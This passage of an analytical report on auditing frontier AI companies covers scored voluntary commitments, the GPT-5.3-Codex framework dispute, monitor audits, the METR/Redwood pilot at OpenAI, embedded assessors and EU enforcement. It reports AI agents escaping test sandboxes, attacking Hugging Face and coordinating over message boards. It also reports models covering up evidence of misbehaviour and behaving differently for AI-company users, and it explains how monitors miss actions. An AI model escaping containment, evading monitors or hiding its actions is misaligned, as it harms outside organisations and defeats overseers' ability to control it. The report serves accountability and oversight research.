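*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, had similar results. It rated 412 claims from model cards and benchmark reports on a three-point scale. Overall, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

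### Scoring whole companies

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

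One indicator covered the companies' promise to empower their "trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection received the point.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, meeting four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 out of 48, or 21%.

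A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish such evidence. Full marks can also mislead. Eight companies got them for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues point out that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

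Companies can therefore raise their scores by writing more. At the end of 2024, OpenAI lacked the point for a programme to detect insider threats. It later mentioned "Insider-Risk programs" in a single sentence of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Under the study's rules, that sentence might well earn the point, whatever the programmes' size.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would adopt policies with "red lines" for the risks of their models by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

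Some of the late companies caught up. According to Gallagher, xAI's first draft was mostly placeholders, and a more complete policy followed in August 2025, six months late. Meta has also published a framework. But in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recommended that Mistral publish a full one. The new policies can't be credited entirely to the Seoul promise, since European and American laws had by then begun to require them.

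The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies more on judgement than the other two projects. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. The Future of Life Institute published these grades, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported which companies had answered its survey:

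| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
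| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The four companies that didn't answer the survey have the four lowest scores. Companies that neglect safety may be less likely to answer surveys, but the reviewers also had less evidence about these four, which may have lowered their grades. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, released a justification and references for each of their 480 scores.

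Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers download the weights and choose their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to grades for filters and monitoring, which Mistral can't run on other people's computers, but it doesn't explain the lack of a full safety framework, which Mistral could write for an open model too. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have been more generous.

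Security is a better reason to withhold details, because a company that explains exactly how it guards its weights may help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they think the other companies could probably disclose more without much danger, because at least one company met each indicator on weight security.

### Broken, weakened or impossible to check

Developers can get low grades for very different kinds of conduct. In August 2025, xAI came close to plainly breaking a promise. According to Gallagher, its new policy barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

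Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, arguably poses a greater risk of escaping control. That is a good reason for a rule to cover coding models, but it doesn't show whether xAI's rule did. If the policy made no exception for them, as Gallagher's description suggests, xAI broke it. The auditor could conclude this because xAI had specified a test, a number and a consequence.

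A company can also change a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy, because the company has a lot to lose by reporting a dangerous capability. A weaker promise reduces some of that pressure but also removes much of the protection.

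An auditor needs the earlier version of a promise to detect that it has been weakened, and needs to know which document is legally binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. This document is separate from Anthropic's scaling policy, which is more detailed but remained voluntary. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied.

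Some policies state when the company may lower its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows this if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, but they would have trouble comparing its safeguards with the other developer's.

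Outsiders often cannot check promises of resources. Suppose Alder announces that its safety researchers will receive 20% of its computing power over four years. Alder owes them 4,000 chips if it means 20% of the 20,000 it has that day, but 20,000 chips if it means 20% of all the chips it will have later and it grows to 100,000. A researcher who resigns after a year might tell a newspaper that the team never received its share, Alder might answer that it has three years left, and both statements could be true. To find out how much the team received, an auditor would need Alder's internal records of which team used which chips.

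### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The dispute is largely about how to interpret one table.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model's weights, prevent misuse by customers, and have "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if it uses the model on a large scale internally. Misalignment means that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

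OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. It wasn't certain that the model had reached that level but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that this classification activated the associated safeguards. Later in the card, it described its monitoring of the model inside the company as asynchronous, which means it can detect harmful actions afterwards but can't block them. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, the document in which it justifies its safeguards.

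*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project also alleged a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous in a note in the system card. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

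The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. A column next to the list of safeguards describes the risks they address. One is that a model with long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation. If the safeguards exist to prevent that, they are less necessary for a model that can't act alone for long. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments OpenAI may use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm.

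But the requirement mentions only large-scale internal use, not autonomy. The long-range autonomy entry in a separate table already calls for a misalignment safeguards report for models that are High in any tracked category. OpenAI's reading would make the cybersecurity requirement largely repeat that entry. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, although OpenAI may well have intended the other.

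Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and used substitutes. Nolan quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's own experts had confirmed the conclusion. The card's other evidence is mixed. OpenAI took the model's success in the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that it still made progress after tens of hours of analysis, but it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security company Irregular.

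OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking it.

Both sides argue from the same documents, so they agree on much of what happened. OpenAI adopted the wording in April 2025. It explained its narrower reading of that wording on the day it released the model, without amending the framework first. It didn't claim that its internal monitoring met the disputed standard. It is up to the authorities to decide whether this broke California's law, and the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

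The argument resumed in July 2026, after two other OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. His question is fair for the newer models, but their behaviour in July can't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

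Several experts also argued that the newer models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston noted a possible objection, which is that the definition refers to exploits for unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have found the most serious kind. But a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The framework lists the use of previously unknown flaws as an example of novelty, and the models did use one, so whether they meet this second criterion depends mainly on whether their target was hardened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold.

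### Whether the safeguard ran

Public documents can show whether and when a company published a policy, and whether its statements contradict one another. They may also contain evidence that a safeguard is weak. OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that outside testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful material that its monitor should have blocked, and found 132 cases it missed. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a general method of getting past the safeguards in about ten hours. The method worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts per request.

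These figures describe how well the monitor performed when OpenAI had switched it on for a test. The 2,151 hours of testing also used earlier models and an earlier version of the blocking rules. The results don't show that the monitor ran for every customer every day after the release.

Alder's system card said in June that a filter screens all questions about biology. An engineer turned the filter off in August, but the card still said the same thing in September. The card agrees with Alder's safety policy and everything else Alder has published, so an auditor could read every page without finding a contradiction. A business customer might notice the change by asking a question that the filter should have blocked. Otherwise, the only evidence of it is in the settings and logs on Alder's servers.

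## What do auditors find when they are let inside?

An auditor who could read those settings and logs could discover within minutes that Alder had turned off its biology filter. She would ask whether the safeguard is part of the design, whether Alder has switched it on everywhere it claims to, and whether it keeps working over time. Developers rarely let outsiders check. In 2026 a few companies admitted small teams for days or weeks. The teams found weaknesses, but they saw only part of each system and usually published less than they learned.

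### Auditing a monitor

Suppose Alder declares that "a monitor checks everything our internal agents do". An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code on the company's computers. The monitor is a second model that reads the agents' actions and flags suspicious ones for a person to review. The auditor looks at 90 days of records:

| Question | Evidence | Result at Alder |
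|---|---|---|
| Does the design cover all agents? | Configuration files and source code | Agents started from one old tool never reach the monitor |
| Is the monitor switched on where Alder claims? | A count of all actions, a count of checked actions, and sampled logs | It checked 43 million of 50 million actions |
| Does it work over time? | Planted test actions and dated records of changes | It flagged 80 of 100 planted violations and was off for four days |

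Most of the shortfall came from the configuration. Agents started from the old tool took 5 million actions, so only 45 million were eligible for monitoring. The monitor handled about half a million of those a day and was off for four days, which accounts for the remaining 2 million unmonitored actions.

The auditor needs to get the total of 50 million from a record separate from the monitor's logs, such as the bills for running the models, because actions that never reached the monitor don't appear in its logs. She can draw 300 actions at random from that record and look for the monitor's verdict on each. At Alder, about 42 of them would have no verdict. If all 300 had one, she could say with 95% confidence that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of actions.

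The agents must not be able to access those records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It argued that companies should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the monitor recognises a violation. To test this, the auditor has agents carry out harmless actions that look like violations, without telling the monitor's operators when to expect them. The monitor flagged 80 of 100 such actions, so its true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If real violations were spread evenly over all actions, the monitor would catch about 69% of them (86% coverage × 80% detection). It would catch a smaller share if an agent looked for unmonitored routes. The auditor should also check how soon a person reads each flag, because a flag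 left unread for a week gives little protection.

The auditor can find the four-day outage with the least effort by checking the change records. If she instead tested the monitor on five random days, she would have a 21% chance of picking at least one of the four. A dated record of every change would show her when the outage happened and who caused it, provided that Alder's staff can't switch off the monitor without creating an entry.

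### Three weeks at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested a real monitor at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and find out whether agents could disable or get around the system. They also wanted to try an arrangement that gives outsiders deep access to a company's internal systems.

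Each organisation sent one researcher. CNA reports that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The auditors found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or security restrictions. They also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or more capable models was eligible for monitoring.

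That estimate measures eligible traffic and leaves out weaker models. Eligible traffic can still go unchecked, as it did during Alder's outage, so the share that OpenAI actually monitored may have been lower. Two researchers with access to the code couldn't narrow the range to less than 19 percentage points, which suggests that an accurate count takes more time or better records than they had. The result would refute a claim that the monitor covers all agents, but not a claim that it covers most of them.

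OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, they could independently disclose whether a company had removed something important, but this time they couldn't. They said they expected more transparency in future. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, citing CNBC, adds that the two organisations did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

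OpenAI has told METR and Redwood that it has patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production. They have not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the weaknesses are gone. Checking the patches should be much less work than finding the flaws, because the researchers could repeat the attempts that succeeded before and see whether they now fail.

The pilot also covered only the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring while the researchers worked, and the summary did not appear until 22 October. By then, coverage could have improved a lot, but it could also have worsened in places, since new tools can open routes that nobody has connected to the monitor.

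Anthropic had admitted a METR employee for a similar exercise earlier in the year. The employee spent three weeks attacking a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems and also found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version (METR, 2026). METR published more detailed findings in May. Two exercises are too few to compare the companies, particularly as the researchers examined different systems. But within three weeks, one or two outsiders at each company found weaknesses in its monitors that its own engineers had apparently missed.

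### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers often take for granted that models are isolated during tests. To measure how well a model can hack, testers give it practice targets in a closed environment called a sandbox. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some of these tests lower the model's other safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so the sandbox may be the main protection left. In the summer of 2026, several sandboxes proved less isolated than the testers believed.

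The best documented case is OpenAI's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working in an isolated test. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

Some warning signs had appeared earlier. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's researchers later revealed that agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May. The board was removed in early July, and three days later the agents found another way to communicate. An auditor who had sampled the agents' network traffic in June might have discovered the board before anyone outside the company was harmed.

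Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist later went to OpenAI's premises to investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

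The investigators had six days on site. OpenAI at first allowed only two, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The broad account of a co-ordinated attack probably doesn't depend on any one of those reports, but finer judgements, such as what motivated the attacking agents, are less secure.

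The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that most of the work concerned the last week. The investigators didn't examine the earlier episodes during training, a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and repairs. They could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but they couldn't determine whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether its sandboxes are now secure.

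On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that three of its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests took place in April, about three months before the public learned of them.

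Not For Private Gain reports that Meta's models also gained access to another organisation's systems after someone accidentally left the models outside a sandbox. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, misconfigurations by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

All of this can happen without anyone lying about isolation. A developer that hires a testing firm may honestly repeat the firm's assurance that a sandbox has no internet connection. If several developers rely on the same firm, one mistake by the firm can make all their statements false.

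The three questions from Alder's monitor also work for a sandbox. The auditor reads the network settings to see whether the design blocks outside traffic. During the test, she runs a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a server she controls. Afterwards, she compares the traffic recorded at the edge of the network with the list of permitted connections and checks whether anyone changed the settings during the test. The program is the most useful of these checks for catching an honest mistake, because it doesn't depend on what the engineers believe they built. It has to run in the same environment as the model, at the same time, because a closed sandbox may be open a day later.

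### Four assessors from November

Short visits can't show whether safeguards keep working. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised longer stays by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, the same week that California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that examines the calculations inside them). OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

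| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
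| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying the models' internal calculations | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms at length, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for anyone comparing a declaration with practice. The second METR assessment could fill part of this gap, because it would examine a safeguard that OpenAI says it operates. Apollo's work also covers part of it, by testing claims that OpenAI might otherwise make on its own authority. But neither would reveal that someone had switched off a filter for business customers.

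The access also falls well short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as telling NPR, "Nobody has access to internal Slack." Slack is the messaging service where employees discuss their work, and an auditor could learn from it when people found out that a safeguard was off. Apollo's team may discuss confidential matters only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the team must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

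Employees may hesitate to talk in any case. OpenAI had recently fired three people who worked on safety, and thezvi reports that the stated reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even if the firings were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

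OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they can use a set procedure to get a formal statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

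AI companies worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to competitors, according to CNA. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models in one of them, though METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. Requiring assessors to use OpenAI's devices on OpenAI's premises is a reasonable response to such risks. The list of approved employees is harder to defend as a security measure, because the assessors' confidentiality agreement could cover conversations with anyone.

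### Apollo's complaint

The scope of Apollo's work was in dispute within three weeks. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the organisation had said it would investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It planned to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
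3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering part of one model's training. He said OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised, according to Infobae, citing TechCrunch. The part in dispute is reinforcement learning.

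Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company planned to give at the start. He said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and Apollo could request more.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI's terms divide Apollo's work into two stages and describe only the access for the first. Chen may have been defending the first stage, while Meinke objected to a limit he understood to apply to all of Apollo's work. The largest run may also be the most valuable single thing to examine and still be a small part of what Apollo needs.

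If Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo can't properly assess all four claims. Records from one reinforcement-learning run could show whether that run rewarded subversion, which bears on the first claim, but not whether other stages of training did. Nor would they show what models have done since then on OpenAI's own computers, which is the subject of the third claim. Experts TechCrunch consulted agreed that such a limit would prevent a credible judgement about whether OpenAI's systems pursue their creators' goals. Nightingale called the access insufficient in a memorandum and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

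Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. OpenAI hasn't said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate, and Apollo's final report has no announced date. A list of requests, with the date and OpenAI's answer to each, would be more informative than either man's summary. Apollo could include one in its report, because OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

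### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made the first promise on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

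The work METR has listed on Anthropic since then is more conventional. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, then published reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Reviewing a company's report can reveal weak arguments and missing evidence, but it is less likely to reveal that a safeguard described in the report isn't running, unless the reviewers can also inspect the system. The three-week exercise in March came closer to what Amodei proposed six months later, although it covered only some of Anthropic's systems.

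### Who pays and who can publish

An auditor's independence depends partly on money. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to refuse bad terms more easily than a firm that depends on fees from developers. The main audience for Goodfire's work, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work look more like consulting than auditing. Thezvi relays a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

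Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. If METR published something OpenAI considered unfair, OpenAI could decline to invite it again, and METR would lose the chance to study systems few outsiders have seen. Evaluators can recognise this risk without being threatened. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions it describes largely match those in Apollo's announcement.

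Longer visits risk making auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo says auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. Rotating the assessors every few months might reduce the risk while preserving that access, though each new team would have to learn the systems again.

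Publication rights have varied considerably, even between evaluations by the same organisation. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the resulting post (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models for it, and the report states that, except where noted, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions.

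| Work | What readers can learn about redactions |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Evaluators say whether any mattered to their conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Evaluators say whether any mattered to their conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, October | Evaluators couldn't disclose them independently |
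| Apollo's assessment, from November | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

A developer can publish a statement about redactions without revealing any secrets. With that statement, readers know whether they are seeing the whole basis for a conclusion, and it is harder for a company to remove a damaging finding by calling it confidential. Apollo's terms are fairly good in this respect, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

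The rule on interviews is weaker. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off in October, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

### How much assurance?

Two auditors who report finding no problem can mean very different things. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor says that nothing she saw suggested a statement was wrong, from reasonable assurance, in which she has done enough work to say that it is right in all important respects. Auditors of computing services also distinguish reports on how a control was designed on a given date from reports on how it operated over a period.

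A one-day visit to read the configuration of Alder's monitor would support an opinion on its design. Ninety days of counts, samples, tests and change records would support an opinion on its operation. The auditor could then write that the monitor checked 86% of actions between two dates, which would be far more useful to customers than a statement that Alder's monitoring is "robust".

It is much easier to show that a problem exists than that it doesn't. METR and Redwood needed to find only one weakness to show that agents could have escaped OpenAI's monitor. Finding none in three weeks would have given limited assurance at best, because two people can't try everything. Apollo faces this difficulty with its claim that models have never attempted subversion inside OpenAI. If it read 3,000 random records of agents' actions and found no attempt, up to one action in 1,000 could still be an attempt,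 or almost 50,000 among 50 million. Targeted searches would find rare attempts more efficiently than random samples, but only if Apollo knew what the attempts looked like.

An embedded assessor who uses an employee's account might also see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Transluce reported in August that models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave somewhat more cautious answers to users who appeared to be employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does.

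A shortage of qualified people may limit these audits more than anything else. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team, since nobody else can properly judge the work done in that role. By that standard, the two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitor could examine one system in some depth, but couldn't give an opinion on OpenAI's safeguards as a whole.

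### What companies do with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, examined whether outside findings change anything. Its four authors include Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the proposal for complete compute accounting. They collected 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

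Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. Governments did little more: the researchers could document some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

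The 86% figure is not the share of findings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem quietly to avoid attention, or fix it for several reasons and credit none of them. OpenAI's response to the monitoring pilot is hard to classify. The company credited METR and Redwood's findings with helping to strengthen its safeguards but didn't identify what it had changed. Under a strict reading of the study's criteria, that response might not count, even if every patch is in place and works.

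Outsiders, though, cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix. Developers often cite outside testing as a reason to trust their models, but that reason is much weaker if nobody can tell what happened after the test. The study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

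In a simple follow-up, the evaluator could number each finding, the developer could reply to each by a set date, and the evaluator could then test the repairs and publish how many had worked. Readers would learn, for example, that nine of eleven weaknesses had been fixed, but not how to exploit the other two. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of the second monitoring assessment, which would be a good opportunity to check the patches from the summer.

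## What can authorities do when a declaration looks false?

METR can check OpenAI's repairs only if OpenAI agrees, but public authorities can demand records from an unwilling developer. The European Commission gained such powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. American states have SB 53 and a few similar laws, and also use much older laws against misleading the public.

### A suspected false figure in Brussels

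Suppose an engineer tells the Commission's AI Office that Alder has understated the compute behind Merlin, its smaller model. Alder's documentation gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. With the private synthetic data that Alder left out, the total is 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

The office would probably start with a conversation. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. If Alder's explanation is unconvincing, the AI Act allows four formal steps:

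| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check a provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Demand documents and any further information needed to show compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information gathered is insufficient, or there may be a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with access to it |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measures are necessary and appropriate | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict the model's availability in the EU |
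| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Impose a penalty that reflects the nature, gravity and duration of the breach |

According to Mondaq, each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and a warning about the fines for an inadequate answer. The Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for obstructing an evaluation. Alder could be fined for replying with a worksheet that still left out the synthetic data, even if its original figure was an honest mistake.

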